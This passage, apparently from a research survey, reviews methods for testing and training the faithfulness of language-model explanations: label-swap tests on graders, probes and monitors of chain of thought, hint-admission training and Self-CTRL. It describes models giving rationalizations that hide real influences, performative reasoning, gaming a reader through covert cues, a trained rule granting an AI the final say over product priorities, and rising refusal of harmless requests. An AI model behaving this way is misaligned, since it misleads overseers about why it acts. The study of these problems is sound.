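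The experimenters therefore knew what had caused the new answers and could compare the model's reasoning with that cause. When they had steered the model to a wrong answer, it sometimes gave false premises that supported the answer and sometimes true premises that didn't. Often the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them either. An explanation-only test would favor false premises that support the wrong answer, because they would help a reader predict it, while true premises might lead the reader to the answer the model would have given without steering.

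Some definitions of faithfulness have the same weakness because they concern only the link between an explanation and the decision. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) calls an explanation faithful if it depends strongly on the label the model has to explain. During training, its method rewards the model for being as uncertain as possible about what to write when the label is hidden. A press officer who knows only that the bank refused a loan, and not how it decided, could still write a letter that meets this definition.

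Wiegreffe and colleagues make the more modest claim that an explanation must at least be connected to the model's prediction. They point out that a large model trained both to label cases and to imitate human explanations might learn to do both well while using different information for each. One of their tests adds noise to the input and checks whether labels and explanations are similarly robust to it. Sia and colleagues object that a system will score well on such a test whenever changing its label changes its explanation enough, even if the original explanation was unfaithful.

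### Keeping the verdict and changing the label

If an irrelevant cue changes a model's explanation but not its verdict, the verdict alone can't account for the change. Tapwal and colleagues used this idea to study automated graders. Five language models with seven to nine billion parameters chose the better of two summaries or declared a tie, then explained their choice. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. When two people checked 100 pairs, one found no clear winner in 94 of them and the other in 92.

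The researchers then added labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences. They also tested swapped labels and a "placebo" label that sounded credible but contained no relevant information. The table shows how often each grader preferred summary A in 1,000 comparisons.

| Grader | No labels | A labeled as a language model's work | Labels swapped | Placebo labels |
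|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but it's hard to say how. If the graders had simply preferred one label, swapping the labels should have moved them towards summary B, yet all five still favored A. Tapwal and colleagues report minimal movement towards the outcome that the misleading labels favored in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the graders' preference for A under these labels as strong anchoring.

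To study the explanations, they kept only the comparisons in which a grader gave the same verdict with swapped labels as with none. For Mistral, this left 550 comparisons, all of them won by A. They converted each explanation into an embedding and measured the change between the two versions, *e* and *e*′, as

δ = [1 − cos(*e*, *e*′)] / 2

where cos is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Identical explanations score 0 and the largest possible difference is 1. They report an average change of about 0.75 to 0.81 for every grader, which they take as evidence of substantial rewriting.

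These figures are doubtful. By the formula, a change of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, so the two embeddings would point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two short explanations of why the same summary is better. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the measured change was only 0.14 to 0.18. The reported change was also about as large with the original and placebo labels as with the swapped ones, so it can't be specific to misleading labels.

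A second measure scored each explanation 1 if it was closer to a description of the favored label, 0 if it was closer to a description of the other label, and 0.5 for a tie. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three graders at most 0.10. Every average is below 0.5, although Tapwal and colleagues single out Mistral and Llama for aligning their explanations with the labels. They give no score for the explanations written without labels, so readers cannot tell whether the labels raised the scores.

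The design is better than these measurements. It can detect an influence that the explanation-only test misses, because both versions of the explanation accompany the same verdict. But even a reliable change in the text wouldn't prove the explanation was unfaithful. A grader might choose A for its fluency when there are no labels and for its label when there is one, and describe both choices accurately. Tapwal and colleagues regard stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

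Their formal definition of faithfulness is harder to accept. It requires that a reader who knows all the relevant evidence learn nothing more about the verdict from the explanation. If a grader's explanation stated that it had preferred A because of the label, this would help such a reader predict the verdict, so the explanation would count as unfaithful even though it accurately described a badly made decision.

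### True reasons that do not predict the decision

Conversely, an explanation can give the real reason without revealing the decision. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) found some examples in explanations written by people. The study used 225 sentence pairs from SNLI whose first sentence was originally a photo caption. For each pair, five annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the caption, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Later, the same five judged the second sentence against the photo itself.

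In 170 of the 225 pairs, the annotators' disagreement changed in amount or kind between caption and photo. For these pairs, the researchers compared the two explanations each annotator had written, which made 850 comparisons.

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

They couldn't classify the remaining 31. A second person independently classified 101 of the comparisons and agreed with the first on 89 percent.

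In one of the 14 cases with the same reason and different labels, an annotator judged whether a scene was in Colorado. The annotator chose "neutral" for the caption, explaining that the people could be in Colorado, and "contradiction" for the photo, because there was no evidence that it was Colorado. Both explanations express the same uncertainty about the place, so a reader who knows the standard definitions would predict "neutral" both times and be wrong about the photo. To predict the photo's label, the reader would have to know that this annotator sometimes treated a lack of evidence as a contradiction.

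The 14 cases are 1.6 percent of the comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how often the same reason leads to different decisions on the same evidence, because the annotators saw a caption one time and a photo the other. However, Riedler and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which annotators gave similar reasons for different labels.

In the 157 cases with the same label and different reasons, a reader can't tell from a correct prediction which reason the annotator had. For example, one annotator twice rejected a statement about a girl learning a new program, first because she was playing and then because her parents were missing from the photo. A reader could predict "contradiction" from either explanation.

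### When a failed prediction counts against an explanation

If true reasons can fail to predict a decision, it isn't obvious that a chance-level result says anything about faithfulness. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. An explanation that gives the reasons for a decision supports that decision more than the alternatives.
2. A reader who understands such an explanation can therefore name the decision more often than by chance.
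3. The reader in the test understood the explanations.
4. The reader did no better than chance.

If all four are true, the explanations don't give the reasons for the decisions. But each premise can fail.

The first premise often fails for short explanations, such as the earlier letter that named the length of employment without saying how long it was. It also fails when a decision is arbitrary. If two applicants are equally good and the bank can lend to only one, "There was nothing to choose between them" may be completely accurate, but it fits either decision.

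The second premise fails if the reader doesn't know the standard that the model applied. "Repayments would take up 38 percent of income" supports a refusal if the bank's limit is 35 percent and an approval if it is 40.

A technical explanation may let only some readers predict the decision. "The debt service coverage ratio is 0.8" means that the borrower's income covers only 80 percent of the repayments. A banker will predict a refusal from this, while someone who doesn't know the term can only guess. Explanations can also refer to something outside the text. A reader who hasn't seen the March letter can only guess from "The problem we raised in March remains".

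The fourth premise needs a large enough sample. A reader who is right 60 percent of the time in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of getting half or fewer of 40 balanced decisions right.

An experimenter can address most of these objections by giving the reader the bank's rules, a glossary and any earlier letters. If the explanation depends on the file, the reader should have that too, with the input-only baseline for comparison. Running the model several times on the same application would show whether the decision was arbitrary. If the reader still can't tell refusals from approvals, the letters most likely don't contain the reasons.

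How much a failure counts depends on how often faithful and unfaithful letters lead to correct predictions. Suppose a reader correctly names the decision for 95 percent of faithful letters and 80 percent of unfaithful ones, and the experimenter initially thinks a letter is equally likely to be either. A correct prediction raises the probability that the letter is faithful only to 54 percent:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

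A wrong prediction lowers it to 20 percent:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20

A failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a success in this example, because unfaithful letters usually pass as well.

The result reverses if the faithful letters are too technical for the reader. If the reader predicts the decision correctly from only 55 percent of the faithful letters but still from 80 percent of the unfaithful ones, a letter that leads to a wrong prediction is 69 percent likely to be faithful. An experimenter who kept only the letters that led to correct predictions would tend to replace accurate technical explanations with plausible made-up ones.

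### Arguing for every outcome

An explanation can predict a decision merely because its writer knew the decision and argued for it. To test for this in a bank's loan decisions, an experimenter can have a model that doesn't know the decision write the best case for refusing each loan and the best case for approving it. A reader then sees both arguments, but not the loan file, and has to say what the bank's model decided.

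The prompts for this already exist, although researchers wrote them for another purpose. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) studied how explanations affect people's and models' judgments of whether an answer is plausible. It asked a model to argue in at most two sentences that an answer was plausible "no matter what", and in a separate prompt that it was implausible. The model could be as creative as it needed to be.

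If the reader picks the real decision only half the time, the model can argue equally well for either outcome. A letter's success in the ordinary explanation-only test then shows only that it argues for the decision that was made, which any writer who knew the verdict could do. If the reader picks correctly more often, they found one argument more convincing than the other, probably because the facts favor it. For example, a letter that recommends lending to someone with two recent defaults will sound strained however well the model writes.

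Chance is the wrong baseline when most cases have a clear answer. The classifier in NILE compared an argument for each label and chose the correct one for more than 84 percent of SNLI examples from the arguments alone.

The experimenter can then replace the commissioned argument for the real decision with the letter that the bank's model wrote to explain it. Suppose the reader picks the real decision 75 percent of the time with the commissioned argument and 85 percent of the time with the original letter. The increase may be due to a better account of the decision, but it may also be due to a difference in style or length, so a second model should first rewrite the original letter and the commissioned arguments in the same style.

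The control shows how well a writer can do knowing the verdict and the file, but not whether the original letter is faithful. A letter written to hide the effect of a manager's note by citing debts could be more convincing than any commissioned argument.

### Whether it is enough for an explanation to be useful

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that an explanation has to do better than a rationalizer could. The paper is about language models that predict and explain human choices, but the argument also applies to models that explain their own. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system can do the first two by combining a good predictor with a text generator that produces persuasive rationales without any information about how the decision was made.

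To support a claim that it has explained people's decisions, a study would have to specify what the explanation is supposed to identify, such as a preference, a rule or the information a person paid attention to. It would also have to show that weaker alternatives fail the same test, including a narrator who sees the outcome before writing the reasons, one who repeats textbook theories, and one selected because its explanations please the judges. The evidence has to suit the claim, and the conclusion can cover only the tasks and people that the study tested.

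Wang gives the example of a model that predicts how people choose between gambles and explains their choices by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Accurate predictions don't confirm that explanation, because a general dislike of risk could produce many of the same choices. A better test would change what people count as a gain or a loss, or use gambles for which the two theories predict different choices.

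Wang discusses a pragmatic view on which a rationale counts as an explanation for a given purpose if it helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision. He accepts this view for explanations meant for users, and objects only when researchers treat usefulness as evidence about what caused the decision. Others point out that people's explanations are unreliable too. In one experiment Wang cites, experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. Wang replies that psychologists therefore treat people's explanations as data that need checking.

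For many purposes, a letter explaining a bank's decision is useful only if it is right about what the bank would decide in other circumstances. An applicant who reads that her debts were the problem may spend a year paying them off. If the real cause was her postcode, the bank's model will refuse her again. Being able to predict the first refusal from the letter doesn't help her. A clerk who only sorts letters into refusals and approvals, however, doesn't need to know the cause.

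Predicting altered cases comes closer to what the applicant needs, but a rationalizer can do well at this too. In the previous section's explanation swap, other models' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain. By Wang's standard, only the remaining tenth could count as evidence that a model's explanation describes its own decision.

The disagreement is clearer in a test that needs no separate reader. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked a model whether a candidate was suitable for a senior software job. When the model said no, they asked it to change at most five words of the résumé so that its answer would be yes. It replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new session, the model read the edited résumé and said yes. Madsen and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because the model's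 behavior matched it.

But many edits could have produced a yes. The model might have rejected the candidate for lack of experience but still accepted a computer science degree to make up for it. A second model that knew ordinary hiring standards could also have suggested the degree. Madsen and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that a model may not need to know anything about its own workings, because if it imitates people well enough both when it decides and when it edits, its explanations will be consistent with its behavior and therefore faithful. Wang's standard would require evidence that rules out such imitation.

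The test's results also varied by model, task and kind of explanation. Edits by Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters passed the test for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. Its lists of the words that a decision depended on passed for two of those three tasks but failed for the reviews. Madsen and colleagues warn that one failure doesn't show that a model is incapable of faithful explanations, since it might succeed with a different prompt. They still regard such failures as a serious problem, because ordinary users won't try six versions of a question.

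### Reasoning that comes before the answer

An explanation can't rationalize a decision that the model hasn't made yet. One way to guarantee that the explanation comes first is to let the deciding model see only the explanation. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) used one component to select passages from a document and another to classify the document from those passages alone. People who read only the selected passages predicted the correct label about as well as the trained classifier did. The classification certainly depended on the passages, but the method doesn't show why the first component selected them. For example, if that component selected only the debts from some applicants' files and only the savings from others', it would in effect be making the decision.

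Tapwal and colleagues tried a similar restriction with their graders. Each grader first wrote notes with quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes, which it could not revise. When the researchers corrected swapped labels after the verdict, graders using this method changed their verdict in 5 to 22 percent of cases, compared with 76 to 85 percent for graders that gave a verdict directly. Part of the difference must come from ties, which made up more than 80 percent of the new method's verdicts. The graders could also see the labels while they wrote the notes, so the labels could still influence which evidence they selected.

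A model that reasons in a chat has the whole case in front of it and may settle on an answer before it writes anything. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested for this in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

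- In forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and made the same model choose an answer at once. Earlier researchers had used this method, also called early answering, to check whether models rely on their reasoning.
- A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the final answer from the activations up to that point.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the partial reasoning. It could name one of the four options or answer "N/A" if the text didn't yet show which one the model had chosen.

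The option to abstain was meant to discourage the monitor from working out the answer itself. This makes the monitor a stricter reader than most in earlier sections, who always had to guess.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarized this by measuring the difference between the monitor's rate of improvement and that of the other two methods. A value near 0 means the answer became clear in the text as fast as it became available in the model.

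| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning has been called "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it is already confident of its answer. When DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant, a probe assigned more than 90 percent confidence to the final answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish.

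A model that honestly discussed each option before reaching a conclusion would also produce a gap, because the monitor had to wait until the text indicated an answer. The probe may also detect something other than a commitment. DeepSeek-R1 answers most of these questions correctly, and a probe could predict its final answer by detecting which option the model associates with the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* partly answers this objection for the models it tested. It concludes that its probes probably detect concepts relevant to the task rather than a separate record of the chosen answer, but that these concepts are enough to determine the answer. The steering experiments support this because changing the activations changed the answers.

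If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut off partway, it didn't need the remaining text to reach that answer. This counts against the causal faithfulness of that text, which may still be faithful in the explanatory sense. For example, if a model decides to refuse a loan as soon as it reads about the applicant's debts and then writes three paragraphs about them, those paragraphs describe the real cause. They are misleading only in implying that the decision was still open while the model was writing.

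Later reasoning can also check an earlier answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first favored an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. Then the model considered the difference between the versions and changed its answer. An experimenter who had stopped the model at 90 percent would have recorded the wrong decision and concluded that the remaining reasoning was unnecessary. Expressions of doubt and changes of direction were also about twice as frequent, per step of reasoning, in responses where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout as in responses where it was, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty.

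In the explanation-only test, an explanation that precedes the decision isn't necessarily a reasoning explanation. To check, the experimenter should force an answer before the model writes any reasoning and compare it with the final one. If the two agree, the explanation may be a justification of an answer the model already had. Such an explanation can make the answer easy to predict because it was written to fit that answer.

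When the answer emerges gradually, the decision is more likely to depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning may still leave out a cause. A manager's note could lead the bank's model to look for problems in the file and discuss only the debts. The refusal would then depend on what the model wrote about the debts, but the model would not have mentioned the note.

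## Training models to write predictive explanations

A developer who scores explanations by how well a reader can use them to predict a model's decisions can also train the model to raise that score. For example, a bank could reward its model whenever a reader correctly predicts a decision from the letter explaining it. The letters might then describe the decisions better. But the score would also rise if the model started using a simpler rule to make decisions, or if the model and the reader came to rely on a cue that no one else would understand.

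### A game between two models

Hase and colleagues tried such training in 2020, in the same paper that introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They trained two T5 models together. One labeled cases and explained its labels, and the other, the reader, learned to predict those labels. The explaining model earned a reward when its explanation helped a reader who had the case, and paid a penalty when the explanation gave the label away by itself:

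reward = α log *p*(*d* | *x*, *e*) − (1 − α) log *p*(*d* | *e*)

Here *p* is the probability the reader gives to the real decision *d*, *x* is the case, *e* is the explanation, and α sets the balance between reward and penalty.

A letter that says only "declined" makes both probabilities high, so it scores low. A good letter also scores low if its reason settles the outcome, as in the letter about repayments above the bank's limit. If the two terms have equal weight, the highest-scoring letter lets a reader who has the file predict the decision but leads a reader without the file to predict the wrong one.

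The results were mixed. In the version that trained most reliably, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58 to 75.21 percent for the rationalizing model on CommonsenseQA. LAS rose in three of four settings, but the only statistically significant change was the reasoning model's rise on SNLI, from −15.83 to −10.08. Even that rise is weak evidence, because retraining the same model with other random seeds, without any game, had raised its score by more. A second version, which used reinforcement learning, was unstable and lowered LAS in two of the four settings.

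Hase and colleagues also warn that joint training may increase "pragmatic drift", in which two models come to use words differently from people. Even without joint training, they found that people were better at predicting people's labels and models at predicting models' labels, by an average of about 13 percentage points.

### Rewarding explanations that support the decision

In a later method, the explaining model acts as its own reader. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from the observation that GPT-4 could cite a hotel review's positive language both as a sign that the review was genuine and as a sign that it was fake. Their score measures how far an explanation moves the model towards its own decision:

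consistency = log [*p*(*d* | *x*, *e*) / *p*(not *d* | *x*, *e*)] − log [*p*(*d* | *x*) / *p*(not *d* | *x*)]

If the model is 80 percent sure that a review is fake before reading the explanation and 90 percent sure afterward, the odds go from 4 to 9 and the score is log(9/4), or about 0.81. By Bayes' rule, the score is the log of the ratio P(*e* | *d*) / P(*e* | not *d*) from the first section, with both probabilities now also conditioned on the case.

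Zhao and Daumé tested three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on hotel and product reviews. With both types of review combined, between 62 and 86 percent of explanations, depending on the model, had negative scores, meaning they lowered the model's confidence in its decision. Some of this may be an effect of the format, since the models had learned to classify reviews without an explanation in the prompt.

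For training, they sampled 80 explanations per review and paired some of the highest-scoring ones with some of the lowest-scoring. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair. The average score rose for every model on both datasets but stayed below zero in three of the six model-dataset combinations.

To test whether the new explanations were also more faithful, the researchers trained "student" models to imitate the deciding model. Each student learned from 10 or 20 reviews with the deciding model's verdicts and explanations, then predicted that model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing any explanations.

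| Student's F1 score | Hotel: Mistral | Hotel: Llama 2 | Hotel: Yi-1.5 | Product: Mistral | Product: Llama 2 | Product: Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 55.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 67.8 |
| With original explanations | 66.2 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 75.5 |
| With trained explanations | 69.8 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 85.2 |

The trained explanations beat the original ones by 1.5 to 9.7 points, which Zhao and Daumé report as an improvement in faithfulness. Leaked verdicts can't account for the gain, because the students saw every verdict during training and no explanations during the test. But the deciding models had F1 scores of 93 or 94 against the correct labels, so a student that learned from the explanations how to spot fake reviews in general would also match most of their verdicts. The results also don't show whether a different reader would benefit,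 because each student had the same architecture as the model it imitated.

A consistency score can also rise because the model has stopped contradicting itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined chains of thought by hand after DPO training for faithfulness. When several faithfulness metrics improved substantially, it was usually because the original reasoning had not fully supported the answer and the new reasoning did. When only one metric improved, the model had sometimes just shortened its reasoning or justified its answer after the fact.

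### Admitting the influence of a hint

The previous section described a bank's model that refuses a loan because of a manager's note and mentions only the debts. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to admit such influences. They add a hint to a question with two possible answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a fake comment that marks one answer as correct. The training then works as follows:

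1. The model reasons about the question with the hint and answers it. It also answers the question without the hint.
2. A reader sees the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model answered without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the hint's influence correctly. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the reader predicts correctly.
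4. The model trains on the successful reasoning and learns to avoid the failures.

The model may keep following hints. It earns the reward if its reasoning shows when a hint changed the answer and contains no claim of an influence that wasn't there.

In one example, the prompt for a legal question about arson included an answer attributed to Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscience professor. Before training, the model gave legal arguments for that answer. After training, it reasoned to the other answer, wrote that it would normally choose that one, and then deferred to Sapolsky. A reader of the second explanation can easily predict how the model would answer if the prompt left out Sapolsky's answer.

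Hase and Potts's main measure, the G-mean, is the square root of the product of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the reader detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. For gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, the reader detected 87 percent of influenced answers, up from 12 percent, with a false alarm rate below 3 percent.

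A second reader, which saw the answers but not the reasoning, did no better after training than before. The improvement must therefore have come from the reasoning. Describing the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training, so Qwen3-235B could already report some of the influence when asked.

The benefit carried over to hints and datasets that the training had not included, but when hints argued against an answer instead of for one, the G-mean rose only from 53 to 57. Training on hints also didn't help readers predict answers to more general variations of a question, so Hase and Potts trained separate models for those. Those models' reasoning became more useful on only two of five datasets. The reader's advantage from seeing it grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice.

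A further experiment suggests why general variations are harder. Hase and Potts put the hint only in the altered question, so the model had to explain in advance how a hint would affect its answer. The model had no information about which hint would appear, so its explanation relied on a guess. If the explanation discussed a fake comment and the altered question cited a professor, it didn't help predict the answer. A bank's letter has the same limitation, since it can't cover every fact that might change.

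### Self-CTRL

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe its behavior across a class of cases. They ask the model how it handles requests of a certain kind, and also give it a request of that kind. It answers each prompt without seeing its answer to the other. The reward depends on how consistent the two answers are, and training can change the explanations, the behavior or both.

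For each update, the model writes several explanations, and the method scores each one against the same sample of behavior. The update makes the model more likely to write explanations that score above the group's average. To change the behavior instead of the explanations, the method scores several responses against one explanation.

#### Coins with a hidden bias

The first experiment had an exact measure of success. Pres and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to simulate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of them, the model also learned to state the probability. For the others, it saw only flips. They then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own simulated flips on 40 of those coins. If the model states *p* and then produces *h* heads and *t* tails, the reward is

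[*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*)

If a model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, its average log score (base 2) is −0.88 for stating a 0.7 probability of heads, −1 for stating 0.5 and −1.10 for stating 0.9. The model scores best when it states the share of heads it produces.

This training left out ten coins. For these coins, the *R*² between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of all the other coins reached 0.62. The model had therefore learned something general about reporting its own behavior, at least for coins. An extra penalty discouraged the model from changing how it flipped the coins, so its flips are unlikely to have become easier to describe.

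#### Rules for refusing requests

The second experiment used ten kinds of sensitive request, such as those involving privacy or discrimination. For each kind, the model wrote a rule of two or three sentences describing what it would and wouldn't write. The reward came from a jury of eight copies of the original model. Each juror saw the rule, a request and the response, and judged whether the response followed the rule. Pres and colleagues told four jurors to judge by a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four by the opposite view, hoping that vague rules would divide the jury.

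The jurors had already seen the response, so they didn't have to predict anything. Pres and colleagues had first asked them how likely a response was under the rule, but changed the question because the answers varied too little to train on. The researchers call this change the method's biggest limitation.

Their final tests did require predictions, and the reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had played no part in the reward. In one test, it wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without seeing the model's rule. In another, it used the rule to write new requests that the model should refuse or accept if it followed the rule. The first column below gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the rule achieved. The second gives the share of requests the model refused among those its rule implied it would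 refuse.

| What training changed | NSG | Refused as the rule implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% |
| Explanations and behavior | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behavior | −0.29 | 62% |

Training made the models' explanations more predictive. Gemini's accuracy was 73.2 percent without a rule, so an NSG of 0.81 implies about 95 percent with one.

The published examples suggest how the rules improved. Before training, the model's rules overstated its caution. Afterwards, they mostly listed extreme harms, even when these were irrelevant to the question. When asked about requests concerning human control over AI, the model wrote that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. It then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant the final say over product priorities. All eight jurors accepted the rule, although they had instructions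 to reject any rule that didn't address the topic of the request.

Such a rule is accurate in a sense, since a reader can infer from it that the model will agree to almost anything less extreme. But a single sentence saying so might have worked as well for all ten kinds of request. It would help to know how Gemini would have scored by always predicting that the model would comply. The other test has a similar weakness, because once a rule names only extreme harms, Gemini's requests for the refusal side include questions such as how to engineer a deadly virus, which most safety-trained models would refuse whatever their stated rules.

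Training the behavior made the model safer on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the share that succeeded fell from 15 to 0.5 percent. But the model also refused about one in ten harmless requests, up from at most 3 percent. The rules did not become more useful for prediction. Without a rule, Gemini's accuracy rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent, because the model now more often responded as Gemini expected. With a rule, Gemini's accuracy rose only from about 71 to 72 percent, based on the reported NSG.

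Without safeguards, the models often drifted towards the same vague principle, "be safe", for every kind of request. They could also have satisfied the jury by promising to refuse everything and doing so, so Pres and colleagues added a reward for answering requests that the rule allowed. The method also needs examples of both compliance and refusal. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every training request, so the jury had almost no refusals to test the model's rules on, and training made the rules only slightly more predictive.

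### Finding out why a score rose

An experimenter needs to test the model on cases unlike those in training to establish that its explanations describe its behavior better. A model can learn a stock statement, such as "I will defer to the professor", that is true of the hints it trained on but gives readers no information about other influences. The bank could train its model to report the effect of managers' notes and then test whether its letters also report the effect of a postcode. The test should include applicants whose postcode made no difference, because a model that always cited the postcode would correctly identify every case where it mattered.

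The score can also rise because the decisions became simpler. Measuring the reader's accuracy without explanations before and after training gives a first indication of whether this happened. For general variations of questions about everyday ethics and law, Hase and Potts found that a rise in this accuracy accounted for the improvement in the score, so the answers had become more predictable but the reasoning was no more helpful. Their reward could also have the opposite effect, because it gave extra weight to cases where the reasoning corrected the reader's mistake, which happened mostly when a hint had changed the answer. When the extra weight was too large, the model followed hints more often.

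A fuller check separates the letters from the decisions. The experimenter has both the original and the trained model explain both sets of decisions, then compares the reader's accuracy. Invented results for the bank might look like this:

| | Original decisions | Decisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the original model | 70% | 82% |
| Letters from the trained model | 73% | 85% |

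Accuracy rose by 15 points, but 12 of them came from changes in the decisions and only 3 from changes in the letters. That may still be welcome if the new decisions are as good as the old ones. But if the bank's model now refuses everyone with debts above a fixed limit, it may be turning away applicants it used to judge correctly.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used DPO to bring explanations closer to estimates of which parts of the input had influenced the decision. The explanations improved less when the trained model explained the original model's decisions than when it explained its own. Some of the larger gain may therefore have come from changes in the decisions, although explaining another model's decisions may also be harder.

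Finally, the explanations may contain cues that only the reader used in training can use. Suppose the bank's model starts its refusals with "Thank you for applying" and its approvals with "Thank you for your application". A reader that trains alongside the model, as in the 2020 game, can learn this code. A fixed reader can't learn the code, but the model can still learn to exploit that reader's biases. If the reader tends to predict a refusal from any long letter, the model will learn to write long refusals.

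Having another model paraphrase the letters would remove a code based on wording or length. Another check is to use a reader from a different family of models, and Self-CTRL's rules passed this check with Gemini as the reader. Zhao and Daumé's students were too similar to the explaining models to serve as this check. Hase and Potts name only one reader for each experiment, so the model that set the rewards apparently also judged the results.

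All three of these papers used models as readers instead of people. In the StrategyQA study by Hong and Roth, explanations that greatly helped model readers barely helped people. A bank that wants its letters to help applicants would have to show some of the trained model's letters to people who had never seen one, and ask them to predict what the model would decide if their circumstances changed.
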